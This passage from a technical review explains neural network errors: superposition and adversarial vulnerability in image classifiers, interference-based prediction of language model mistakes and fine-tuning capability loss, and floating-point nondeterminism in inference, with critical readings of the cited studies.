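Attacks often transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one network also fools another that the attacker never examined. Stevinson and colleagues explain this with the same formula. Rotating all the directions in a network leaves every overlap, and therefore $g$, unchanged. So two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks, even if none of their weights match.

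Correlations in the data can lead separately trained networks to arrange their classes in the same way. When the inputs were independent, the arrangement differed each time the networks were trained, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs for pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours were often active together, the whole arrangement was nearly fixed up to rotation, and 98% transferred.

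In this experiment, attacks transfer between networks because the networks share feature overlaps, so the cause does not lie in any single network. An analyst studying one network would see its overlaps but could not tell whether other networks share them. The experiment can also be read another way, because the correlations that align the overlaps are themselves patterns in the data.

### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

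For tests on real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow linear layer before the logits and varied its width. On CIFAR-10, the widths ranged from two to ten, where ten gives one dimension per class.

For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed each class's logit and compared this with the value predicted from the last layer, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ for each class $c$. They left out the source and target classes, whose logits the attack moves by design. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the altered pixels also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as predicted from the overlaps.

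The table gives the results for changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value. The accuracies come from a separate set of measurements on the same design.

| Width of the bottleneck | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
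| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell in the same way in ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network whose clean accuracy stayed above 94% at every width. The correlation also appeared without a bottleneck. With stronger weight decay, the transformer effectively used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Part of the correlation is just arithmetic, though. The logits are a linear function of the bottleneck, so if an attack moves the bottleneck's activations from the source class towards the target class, the other logits must change by the predicted amounts. The bottleneck has only two dimensions, so the activations have few other ways to move.

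The last column is stronger evidence against blaming the overlaps in this layer for the vulnerability. Widening the bottleneck reduced the average overlap by four fifths but barely improved accuracy under attack. At a width of 2, the attack removed 80% of correct answers, and at a width of 10 it removed 85%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to show that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on images with ordinary blur and noise did improve with width. But the figures also show that a network with little interference between classes can be just as easy to attack. The overlaps in the last layer predict which other classes an attack disturbs, but the weakness that lets it succeed may lie earlier in the network. That weakness could still involve superposition of features that nobody has labelled.

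Toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues justify their claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability. The researchers do not claim that it is necessary, and they expect it to matter most in networks with limited capacity and to be secondary in others.

### Useful patterns or plain bugs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain non-robust features, patterns that help predict the correct label but that a small change can reverse. A network trained for accuracy learns these patterns because they improve its predictions. An attack succeeds by altering real evidence for the label that people can't see.

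Their best-known experiment tests this by training on images that look mislabelled. In the version that Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes and repeats, the steps are:

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Alter every training image slightly so that this classifier assigns it to the next class in the list, and change its label to that class.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images and new labels.
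4. Test the new classifier on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, every label in the new training set is wrong, so a classifier that learned only from the visible content would do worse than chance in the final test. In Nakkiran's repetition, the trained classifier reached 23.7% accuracy when the alterations were limited in how much they could change each pixel, and 33.2% when they were limited in Euclidean length, compared with 10% for guessing. The small alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images. This account also explains transfer, since different networks can learn the same patterns from the same data.

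Nakkiran then showed that some attacks contain no such patterns. He searched for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still answer correctly. These attacks fooled their intended network 98.6% of the time, but they made a newly trained network give the attacker's chosen answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A classifier trained on the resulting images scored just 2.5% in the final test. Nakkiran calls these attacks bugs because they exploit quirks of one network rather than anything in the data.

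A second example has no subtle patterns to learn. The task is to tell almost black images from almost white ones, but one training label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier would tolerate a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

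Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They welcomed the finding that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer between models, because it supported the link between transfer and patterns in the data. Both sides agreed that some attacks exploit useful patterns and others do not. Ordinary attack methods mostly find the first kind, which transfers, and finding the second requires adding a term to the search objective.

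The superposition account matches neither side of this disagreement. In the artificial task, evidence for class 3 is a good feature that becomes a weakness only because it overlaps with classes 1 and 2. Stevinson and colleagues therefore suggest that the same feature can be robust in one arrangement and brittle in another. The relabelling experiment is harder to explain with their account. If an attack only adds unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target, a new network has no obvious reason to learn anything useful from them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but none of their experiments test this.

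### Are the weak features dropped by design?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

Elimadi tested this on the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, making 30 features strong (maximum value 6) and 70 weak (maximum value 0.2). Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

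The 30-to-1 ratio makes this result very likely. Elimadi set the length of the attacks at a tenth of the average input's length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At the highest sparsity, with each feature active on 10% of inputs, the average input has a length of about 9, so the attack has a length of about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take. Never storing a weak feature adds about 0.004 to the average squared error. If the network copied the feature faithfully, an attacker who put the whole change into it could add more than 0.8 to the squared error, so training against these attacks strongly favors dropping the weak features. At lower sparsity the attacks are longer still.

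At high sparsity, ordinary training kept all the weak features, so the network had room for them and adversarial training caused their loss. In a separate experiment with equally strong features, adversarial training also dropped more features than ordinary training did. This supports the claim that adversarial training makes networks keep fewer features, but not the claim that they preferentially drop non-robust ones, because the experiment had no weak group. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from a range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features, so the results don't describe toy networks in general.

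Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the retained ones. This is weak evidence, because a dropped feature's direction has almost zero length. Elimadi rescaled it to length one before measuring its overlaps, so the result mostly reflects what training happened to leave behind. A more convincing test would raise the ratio gradually from 1 to 30 while keeping the attack shorter than the weak features' maximum value.

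Even then, a weak feature in this task is only a rough substitute for a non-robust feature in an image, because Elimadi's network has to reproduce its inputs, not predict labels. The patterns Ilyas and colleagues describe matter because they predict a label, and an attacker can reverse that prediction.

### A feature, a geometry or the data

In the artificial classification task, the attacks succeed because of how the features are arranged. They stopped succeeding when the network had as many dimensions as classes, even though the evidence still determined the correct class in the same way, so the task itself can't be the cause. No single class direction is the cause either, because each works correctly when the others don't overlap with it. Citing the direction $w_t - w_s$ as the cause would only restate the error. The useful explanation is the list of overlaps, together with the fact that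 the network has too few dimensions to avoid them all.

Nobody has been able to reduce superposition throughout an ordinary image classifier while holding the data and the features constant, so the available evidence doesn't show how much of the classifier's vulnerability to attack comes from the way features overlap and how much from the data. The relabelling experiment shows that the data are partly responsible for ordinary attacks. In the black and white images, the failure comes specifically from fitting wrong labels, and stopping training early fixes it without changing any particular component.

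Two attacks on the same photograph can therefore need different explanations, even if they produce the same wrong answer from the same network. One way to tell them apart is to train a new network on the same data and try both attacks on it. An ordinary attack will often fool the new network too, which suggests that it exploits something both networks learned from the data. One of Nakkiran's attacks will almost always fail, which suggests that it depends on the first network's particular weights, though not on any single weight.

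## Language model errors predicted from overlapping concepts

An attacker has to search for an input that makes the effects of many small overlaps add up, but an ordinary question can also bring overlapping concepts together by chance. If this interference causes mistakes, the overlaps should predict which questions a model will get wrong before anyone asks them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Adversarial Concept Search*. Their predictions beat chance in almost every setting, usually by a modest amount.

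### A score for combinations of concepts

Lu and colleagues studied tasks in which a model has to combine things it can already do separately. A model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet fail to give the birth year of the author of *1984*. They score each combination by its compositional interference, computed from the directions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of the features that matter for it:

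$$\text{CI} = \max_i \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

The maximum comes from the direction with the largest total overlap with the others. With two directions, the score is half the absolute cosine between them.

The score comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a list of mostly zero values from fewer measurements. An ideal decoder could recover a few active features exactly if there were no noise, even if their directions overlapped, but the guarantees of accurate recovery weaken as overlap grows when noise is present. Lu and colleagues assume that real networks decode imperfectly, so overlap should cause errors.

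They estimated the directions differently in each of three tasks:

- SCAN is a benchmark of artificial commands such as "jump twice". The direction for "jump" is the average residual stream vector at that word, over many training commands.
- For two-step questions, they took the vector at the last token of each single-step question.
- For facts asked in ten languages, they took the fact's vector from the English question. A set of perpendicular directions, computed from ordinary text, represents the other language.

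In the two language model tasks, Lu and colleagues first grouped similar prompts into clusters and subtracted each cluster's average vector. The result for two-step questions depends on the subtraction. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.21 with it and +0.18 without it. Within each pair of clusters, higher scores went with more errors even before the subtraction. But the clusters differed in their typical angles and error rates, so pooling the data hid the pattern.

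### How well the score finds failures

For the language models, Lu and colleagues kept only combinations whose parts the model got right separately, then ranked them from highest to lowest interference. They evaluated the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of failures among the examples up to a given position in the list, averaged over the positions where failures occur. A random ranking would have a score equal to the overall failure rate.

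| Model and task | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, two-step questions | 78.4% | 87.3% |
| OLMo 7B, two-step questions | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, two-step questions | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, facts in Dutch | 21.9% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, facts in Korean | 71.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, facts in Chinese | 23.7% | 22.6% |

Among the ten languages, Dutch had the largest improvement for Llama 3.2 3B and Korean had the smallest. In two other models, the ranking beat chance for 19 of 20 model-language pairs, 18 of them significantly. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model learned many facts directly in Chinese, so it may not have to combine an English fact with a second language.

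These predictions are useful, but a correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is correct. The method also needs results from some combined questions, because Lu and colleagues used 10% of them to choose the layer at which to measure the angles.

The most thorough controls used SCAN, with small transformers trained from scratch on fully known data. The score generally still predicted errors among commands with the same number of concepts. In 11 of 13 settings, it correlated with errors more strongly than did the frequency of the concepts or how often they occurred together in training.

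Another SCAN experiment helps separate the effects of random crowding from those of structure in the data. Lu and colleagues trained networks on identical examples from different random starting points and kept 75 that made enough errors. If random crowding caused the errors, each network's own angles should predict its failures much better than another network's angles would. For each network, they ordered all 75 angle-based rankings from worst to best at predicting its failures. The network's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so networks trained on the same data seem to share most of the predictive information. However, the networks failed on only about 1.5% of commands, so noise may hide part of the difference.

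### Predicting an error without finding a cause

Lu and colleagues never changed an angle to see whether the answer changed, so their evidence is correlational. Their angles also may not measure interference between features, because the vector for a whole question contains many active features. Suppose two questions each activate ten equally strong features and share three of them, and all the features are at right angles. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.3, although no feature interferes with any other. A high score may therefore mean that the two steps have similar content, and a model might confuse similar steps without any interference, for example by stopping after the first.

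A direct test would be to move one concept's vector away from the other's while the model answers a question involving both concepts. If the model then answered correctly, and moves of the same size in other directions didn't help, the overlap would be a cause of the error.

Even without such a test, a developer who can't afford to translate every question into Russian could find more errors per translation by starting with the facts that have the highest scores. However, the score doesn't identify a component to repair, because it describes a fact and a language together. The same fact may work in Dutch, and other facts may work in Russian. Rotating the fact's vector away from the Russian directions would also change its angles with the other nine languages and with every other concept the model combines it with.

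### Capability loss after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, and often makes it worse at other tasks. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) attributes this loss to new interference. Features rarely occur together in varied text, so training keeps their directions nearly at right angles. But some features almost always occur together in narrow data, so keeping them separate has little benefit.

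Suppose features $a$ and $b$ always occur together in the fine-tuning data. The network can store both along the single direction $u = (f_a + f_b)/\sqrt{2}$, which frees the perpendicular direction $v$ in the same plane. This lowers the interference with all other features $c$ by

$$\sum_c \lambda_c\,(f_c \cdot v)^2$$

where $\lambda_c$ is the importance of feature $c$ multiplied by how often it is active. When space is short, Chen and colleagues argue, training favours the merger.

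Merging the features causes errors on general text that contains $a$ without $b$. If the original directions were at right angles, the readout for each feature is then 1/2, as it is for "Christmas" and "December" when they share a direction and only one appears. If ten features merge, the readout for each of the nine absent ones is only 0.1, and a large error requires many of these small readouts to add up.

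Later layers turn the false readings into a shift $\delta h$ of the final residual stream. If $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the output vectors of the right token and a competitor, the margin between them becomes

$$M_{\text{new}} = M_0 - (w_k - w_y) \cdot \delta h$$

and the competitor wins once the last term exceeds $M_0$. The false readings come from features of the fine-tuning task, so the new errors should favour tokens connected with that task.

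Chen and colleagues checked this by counting new crossings, cases in general benchmark text where the right token outscored a competitor before fine-tuning but not after. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to output "yes" or "no" depending on whether two sentences have the same meaning. In four of the ten most common crossings, a form of "yes" or "no" outscored the end-of-text marker, for a total of 10,457 cases. After training on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, a digit outscored the right token in seven of the ten most common crossings.

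The pattern rules out purely random crowding, but features need not have merged to produce it. Training on thousands of examples that end in "yes" or "no" could simply raise the scores of those tokens everywhere. The crossings measure changes in the output, not in the angles between features. The derivation also uses a loss from toy networks that reconstruct their inputs, whereas fine-tuning trains a model to predict tokens. Researchers could test for merging by measuring the angles before and after fine-tuning. They could also check whether the new errors concentrate on text where one of the merged features appears without its usual partners.

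Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy that adds a penalty to the training loss when the margins between the right token and all its competitors change on a varied set of general examples. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B trained on GSM8K. All three versions also trained on general examples.

| Training method | New crossings | Average accuracy on 44 general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 2.32 million | 66.8% |
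| Half the parameters frozen, chosen by localisation | 2.32 million | 66.9% |
| Penalty on margin changes | 1.55 million | 68.3% |

The penalty also raised accuracy on GSM8K itself, from 71.4% to 73.9%. This is causal evidence that controlling the margins helps. But the penalty acts on the margins directly, so it should help regardless of what had moved them, such as merged features or a general preference for certain tokens.

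The localisation result fits the interference account better. Finding the parameters that matter for the task and protecting the others barely changed the number of new crossings. Chen and colleagues explain that each weight contributes to many features, so changing even a well-chosen weight disturbs unrelated abilities.

The reported counts need some caution. The base model had 18.57 million crossings, and training with the ordinary loss removed 5.75 million and added 2.32 million. That should leave 15.14 million, but the reported total is 4.37 million. The counts include only the top half of the competing tokens, which may explain the gap if the tokens in that half change during training.

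### Moving one feature and watching the others

Steering experiments can show that overlap has an effect because they deliberately move a vector along a chosen direction. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) computed directions for 28 scales of meaning, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of opposites for each scale. They then moved a word's vector along one scale by 35% of the vector's length, rescaled it to its original length, and prompted the model to choose which of two opposites was associated with the word.

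Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made Gemma 3 more likely to call winter kind. Across the scales, these off-target effects were proportional to the cosine between the scale the researchers changed and the one they measured. The interference formula directly implies this proportionality at the input. Finding it in the model's answers, after all the layers, is more informative.

The overlaps in this experiment mostly reflect meaning. People also tend to rate the same things as soft and kind. Survey respondents rated 301 words on the 28 scales, and the words' positions in the models correlated with those ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Three combined dimensions preserved 40% to 55% of the variance in the words' positions and resembled the three that psychologists had found in human ratings. With more than 1,000 dimensions, a model has enough room to keep 28 scales almost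 at right angles, so crowding alone can't explain why the scales overlap so much.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, a transformation that equalises the variance in all directions and removes much of this overlap. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. It reduces off-target effects, but it also removes information contained in the overlaps. Whether the kinder winter counts as an error depends on whether the engineer wanted to make the word more beautiful in the ordinary sense or to change its beauty alone.

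### Training features to overlap less

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tested whether reducing overlap between features makes changes more isolated. They inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They penalised the squared overlaps between features while training the autoencoder. They then froze the feature directions and trained the rest of the model to work with them on mathematics problems.

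Under simplifying assumptions, they proved an upper limit on the average unwanted change in the output when someone changes a feature by $\delta$. The limit is proportional to

$$(d - 1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\mu$ their average squared overlap, $K$ the number active at once and $\sigma^2$ the variance of their strengths. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, no penalty can push the root-mean-square overlap below 0.02. Each side effect is then tiny, but if later layers read every feature along its own direction, the squares of the side effects add up to at least 27 times $\delta^2$ on average.

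In the main test, they replaced the feature for one male first name with the feature for another while the model solved a problem. Twelve names and 30 problems gave 3,960 replacements. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. The model solved the problems about equally well in both cases.

Other measures were less consistent. Compared with no penalty, the text around the name and the set of active features both changed slightly less with the strongest penalty, but more with the two weaker ones. Miller and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of the four settings, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of this inconsistency.

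The name swap is causal evidence that training with a strong penalty makes one kind of intervention more reliable. It doesn't separate accidental overlap from overlap in meaning, because the penalty applies equally to both. The penalty may also have done little harm to performance because the sums don't depend on a character's name. A task that relies on similarities between concepts, such as rating words, would be a harder test.

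The improvement doesn't show that any particular feature was faulty either, because the penalty applies to about 2.1 billion pairs of features, and Miller and colleagues then had to retrain the model around the new directions.

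## Rounding errors that add up to a different answer

A language model can also change its answer when its weights and the question stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model always took the token with the highest logit, which removes all deliberate randomness, but the runs still produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

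Nothing in the system had malfunctioned. The texts differed because the server had added up the same numbers in different orders.

### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually do this arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Both calculations round correctly at every step, but neither gives the exact total of 1,008.

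The unit roundoff $u$ is the largest relative error that rounding a single number can cause. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, keeps 8 binary digits, so $u = 2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%. Another 16-bit format, float16, keeps 11 digits, and the standard 32-bit format keeps 24.

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run these models split long sums among many cores and then add the partial sums together. The software picks the split based on the shape of the calculation, including how many requests it is processing together (the batch). A question that arrives at a busy moment shares its batch with many others, so its sums may run in a different order than at a quiet moment. Thinking Machines Lab notes that repeating the same batch gives identical results, which counts against the popular explanation that the variation comes from cores finishing in an unpredictable order.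 The output looks random only because users can't see or control who else is using the server.

### The error in 4,096 additions

For a sum $s$ of $n$ terms $x_i$, the computed total $\hat{s}$ has an error of roughly

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le n\,u \sum_i |x_i| \ \text{ at worst}, \qquad |\hat{s} - s| \approx \sqrt{n}\,u \sum_i |x_i| \ \text{ typically}$$

The worst case requires every rounding error to push the same way. If the signs vary, most of the errors cancel, just as random camera noise mostly cancels in a linear classifier. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes the square root as a rule of thumb that goes back decades. A dot product with 4,096 terms gives these figures:

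| Precision of the running total | Unit roundoff | Worst case | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | $2^{-8}$ | 16 | 0.25 |
| 32-bit | $2^{-24}$ | 0.00024 | 0.000004 |

Both columns are relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values. When positive and negative terms cancel, the result is smaller than that sum, so the same error can be much larger relative to the result.

The typical figure can understate the error, because rounding errors aren't random. Suppose a machine adds 4,096 ones, one at a time, in bfloat16. The total is exact up to 256, but the next bfloat16 number is 258. Adding another one gives 257, which is halfway between the two, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256. The total stays there, so the final error is 94%. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) reports a similar failure, in which a probabilistic estimate stopped being an upper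 bound for long vectors without negative entries.

Neural network hardware usually stores weights and activations in low precision but keeps the running total in high precision, with little or no loss of speed (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025, *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*). The 32-bit row is therefore the relevant one.

The finished total is often rounded back to bfloat16 for the next layer, which can enlarge a relative difference of 0.000004. Two totals that differ by this fraction usually round to the same bfloat16 number. About once in 1,000 to 2,000 sums, though, a rounding boundary falls between them, and the stored results differ by a whole step, or 0.4% to 0.8% of their size. A layer with 4,096 outputs would have a few such differences, and the following layers would spread them.

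### How a near-tie flips

Small changes in the logits usually don't change the chosen token. If every logit moves by at most $\epsilon$, the top two can swap only when they are within about $2\epsilon$ of each other, since one can fall by $\epsilon$ while the other rises by $\epsilon$.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a model's two most likely next words swapping places between runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, with a different hardware or batch set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first run is 0.125 in logits, which is the spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, moving one of them by a single step would explain the change.

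Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured where such swaps happen. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each text alone and in a batch of 32, then compared the top tokens. In float16, 62 of 32,640 top tokens changed. All 62 had a gap below 0.05, although only 4.3% of all gaps were that small. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

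They then compared number formats on one GPU. The batch changed 320 top tokens in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in the 32-bit format. The smallest nonzero change in the gap was 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, and 8,192 times as large in float16 as in 32-bit. These ratios exactly match those between the formats' step sizes, which is strong evidence that rounding causes the changes.

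The effect can also disappear by accident, depending on text length and batch size. With texts of 512 tokens, a related model gave identical gaps at every batch size tested. With 384 tokens, over half of the gaps changed in batches of 8 or 16, but none changed in batches of 32.

### From one token to another text

Once the model picks a different token, that token becomes part of the input for every later one. For example, in *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 26 to a school maths problem on all three restarts of an unchanged server. Rane then switched on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computations and wouldn't affect the output if arithmetic were exact. The new text matched the old one for the first 46% of its characters, then had one extra word in a restated sentence, and ended with the wrong answer, 13.

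Even rare swaps affect most long texts. If 0.5% of tokens swap, a 500-token answer has a 92% chance ($1 - 0.995^{500}$) of containing at least one. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used this reasoning to predict how often three types of GPU would produce different texts. The predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, so gaps and rounding shifts account for most of the effect. About 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, and the share fell roughly in proportion to the size of the gap. Ten times the precision therefore gives about a tenth of the swaps, but extra precision cannot eliminate them entirely.

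Another remedy is to recompute, in a fixed order, only the tokens whose top candidates have nearly equal scores. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) took this approach with Llama-3.1-8B and found that rechecking 18.56% of tokens was enough to make every text repeatable.

| Measurement | What varied | Changes in 16-bit arithmetic | Changes with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Server load | 80 different texts in 1,000 runs | All identical (fixed order) |
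| Yuan and colleagues | GPU type, GPU count and batch size | Over 90% of texts | 2.2% (32-bit) |
| Cooper and colleagues | GPU type | 31% to 100% of texts | 0.51% or less (32-bit) |
| Chu and colleagues | Batch size | 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens | None in three models (rechecking) |
| Rane | Order of requests | 29% of texts, 1.72% of graded answers | None (fixed order) |

Average scores can hide these changes. Reordering the requests moved accuracy by only 0.22 points in Rane's tests, because some answers became wrong while others became right. Scores on small benchmarks are less stable. On 30 competition problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups that Yuan and colleagues tried.

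Chu and colleagues found that the errors did not accumulate as the model generated text, contrary to Yuan and colleagues' description. They tracked the keys and values, the data that attention stores for each token, and compared them with a reference run. The difference stayed flat until the first swapped token, then jumped by a factor of more than 40 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Correcting the stored data at the swapped tokens, about one to two per text, made the whole text match the reference. The rounding errors therefore add up within each step, and an analyst can identify the word at which two runs diverged but not a component that caused it.

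In one case, researchers found where a difference began. Cooper and colleagues rewrote the linear layers so that every type of GPU adds in the same order, and only one problem still came out differently. They traced it to attention in the first layer, where one GPU's result differed from the others' by about 0.00000006. The difference grew through the later layers until it reached an exact tie. This affected the answer only once across 381,426 tokens, and that GPU's calculation was as valid as the other two GPUs' calculations.

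Rounding explains why two runs differ, but not why the model gave two continuations almost equal probability when only one of them led to 26. A fixed order makes the answer repeatable but not necessarily right, since it could just as well produce 13 every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a model to reduce near-ties by widening the gap between its top two tokens. This cut swaps by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

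### Assigning the error to layers

El arar and colleagues work out how much each layer can contribute to the final rounding error. Their analysis is componentwise, meaning that it follows each neuron's error separately instead of lumping a layer's errors into one number. The key quantity is the condition number of a neuron's sum,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_i |w_i x_i|}{\left|\sum_i w_i x_i\right|}$$

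which they multiply by a similar factor for the activation function. Adding 100 and −99 has a condition number of 199, so an error of 0.1% in the 100 becomes an error of 10% in the result.

Let $\rho_\ell$ be the relative rounding error that layer $\ell$ introduces and $\kappa_\ell$ the largest condition number in that layer. Leaving out the rounding of the activation function, the error after layer $\ell$ is at most about $\varepsilon_\ell = \kappa_\ell(\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \rho_\ell)$. For all $L$ layers, this gives

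$$\varepsilon_L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\kappa_L\,\kappa_{L-1}\cdots\kappa_\ell\right)\rho_\ell$$

Each layer has its own term, but the term also depends on every later layer. Suppose three layers each introduce an error of 0.001 and have condition numbers of 1, 10 and 2. Their terms are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.002. Although the second layer multiplies errors by ten, computing it exactly would remove only its own 0.02. It would still amplify the first layer's error, because the amplification comes from the numbers it adds and not from how it rounds them.

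These terms are also upper limits, and the actual errors may partly cancel. They are more useful for deciding where to use higher precision. El arar and colleagues compute a whole layer in 8-bit arithmetic, estimate the condition numbers, and recompute only the most sensitive neurons in 16-bit. In small image-classification networks, this was often more accurate than using 8-bit arithmetic throughout, and it took fewer computing resources than using 16-bit throughout. The selected neurons aren't faulty, and the selection changes with every input.

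### Telling rounding from a bug

Engineers who train large models need to know whether an unexpected number is a rounding difference or a programming mistake. They split the training across many GPUs, which changes the order of the additions, so even a correct program won't exactly match a simple version that runs on one GPU. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, built a tool that separates the two cases:

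1. Run the trusted single-GPU version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error. The differences between the runs show how much rounding error to expect at each point in the network, and the tool sets its thresholds from them.
2. Run one training step of the distributed version with the same weights and data, and compare its intermediate results with the trusted ones.
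3. If every difference is below its threshold, attribute the differences to rounding. If some are above, look for a bug.
4. To find the bug, give each module (a layer or part of one) the same fresh input in both versions. Errors from earlier modules then can't carry over, and a module that still disagrees contains the mistake.

In one test, a mistake in the first module, which looks up the encoding of each token, had disturbed the results of almost every layer. The fourth step identified that module. The tool took 54 seconds, whereas waiting for the training loss to drift by 3% took 6 hours and 40 minutes. The tool detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in widely used training software. In the two bugs that Jiang and colleagues plotted, the errors were around 100 times the unit of rounding error, while ordinary rounding errors stayed near one unit.

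The thresholds depend on layers barely amplifying small disturbances, which Jiang and colleagues prove for transformers with freshly initialised weights. The method also needs a trustworthy reference, and it would miss a bug whose effects are smaller than rounding error. Within those limits, it gives grounds for concluding that no component is responsible. If rounding changes the output in a near-tie between "Queens" and "New York City", the method should find every intermediate result within its threshold.

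### A flipped bit has an address

Radiation or voltage noise can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and unlike distributed error, this error has a specific location. In a bfloat16 weight of 0.02, flipping the last bit changes the value by 0.6%, but flipping the first bit of the exponent turns it into about $7 \times 10^{36}$. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected damage from random flips and likewise finds that exponent flips are rare but can cause enormous errors.

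Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, injected random bit flips into the weights of language models. A 7-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format has 112 billion bits, so an error rate of one in 100 billion flips roughly one of them. That rate is about the upper end for error-corrected memory in data centres. At low error rates, the corrupted answers were mostly fluent text with broken reasoning, while at high rates the models produced gibberish.

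A fluent wrong answer could therefore come from a flipped bit or from a near-tie. An engineer can tell them apart by comparing the weights in memory with the original file. If a flipped bit is still there, the comparison will show it, and restoring that bit will repair the model. If the cause was a near-tie, the two copies will match exactly.

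## Wrong signs and wrong sums in language model mathematics

Rounding can switch a model between two answers with nearly equal scores, but it doesn't explain where those scores come from. In short sums, many neurons each add a little to the answer's score. In longer calculations, a model sometimes gets every number right but writes one wrong sign. Researchers have traced the wrong sign to layers that also write the right ones.

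### Many rough rules for one sum

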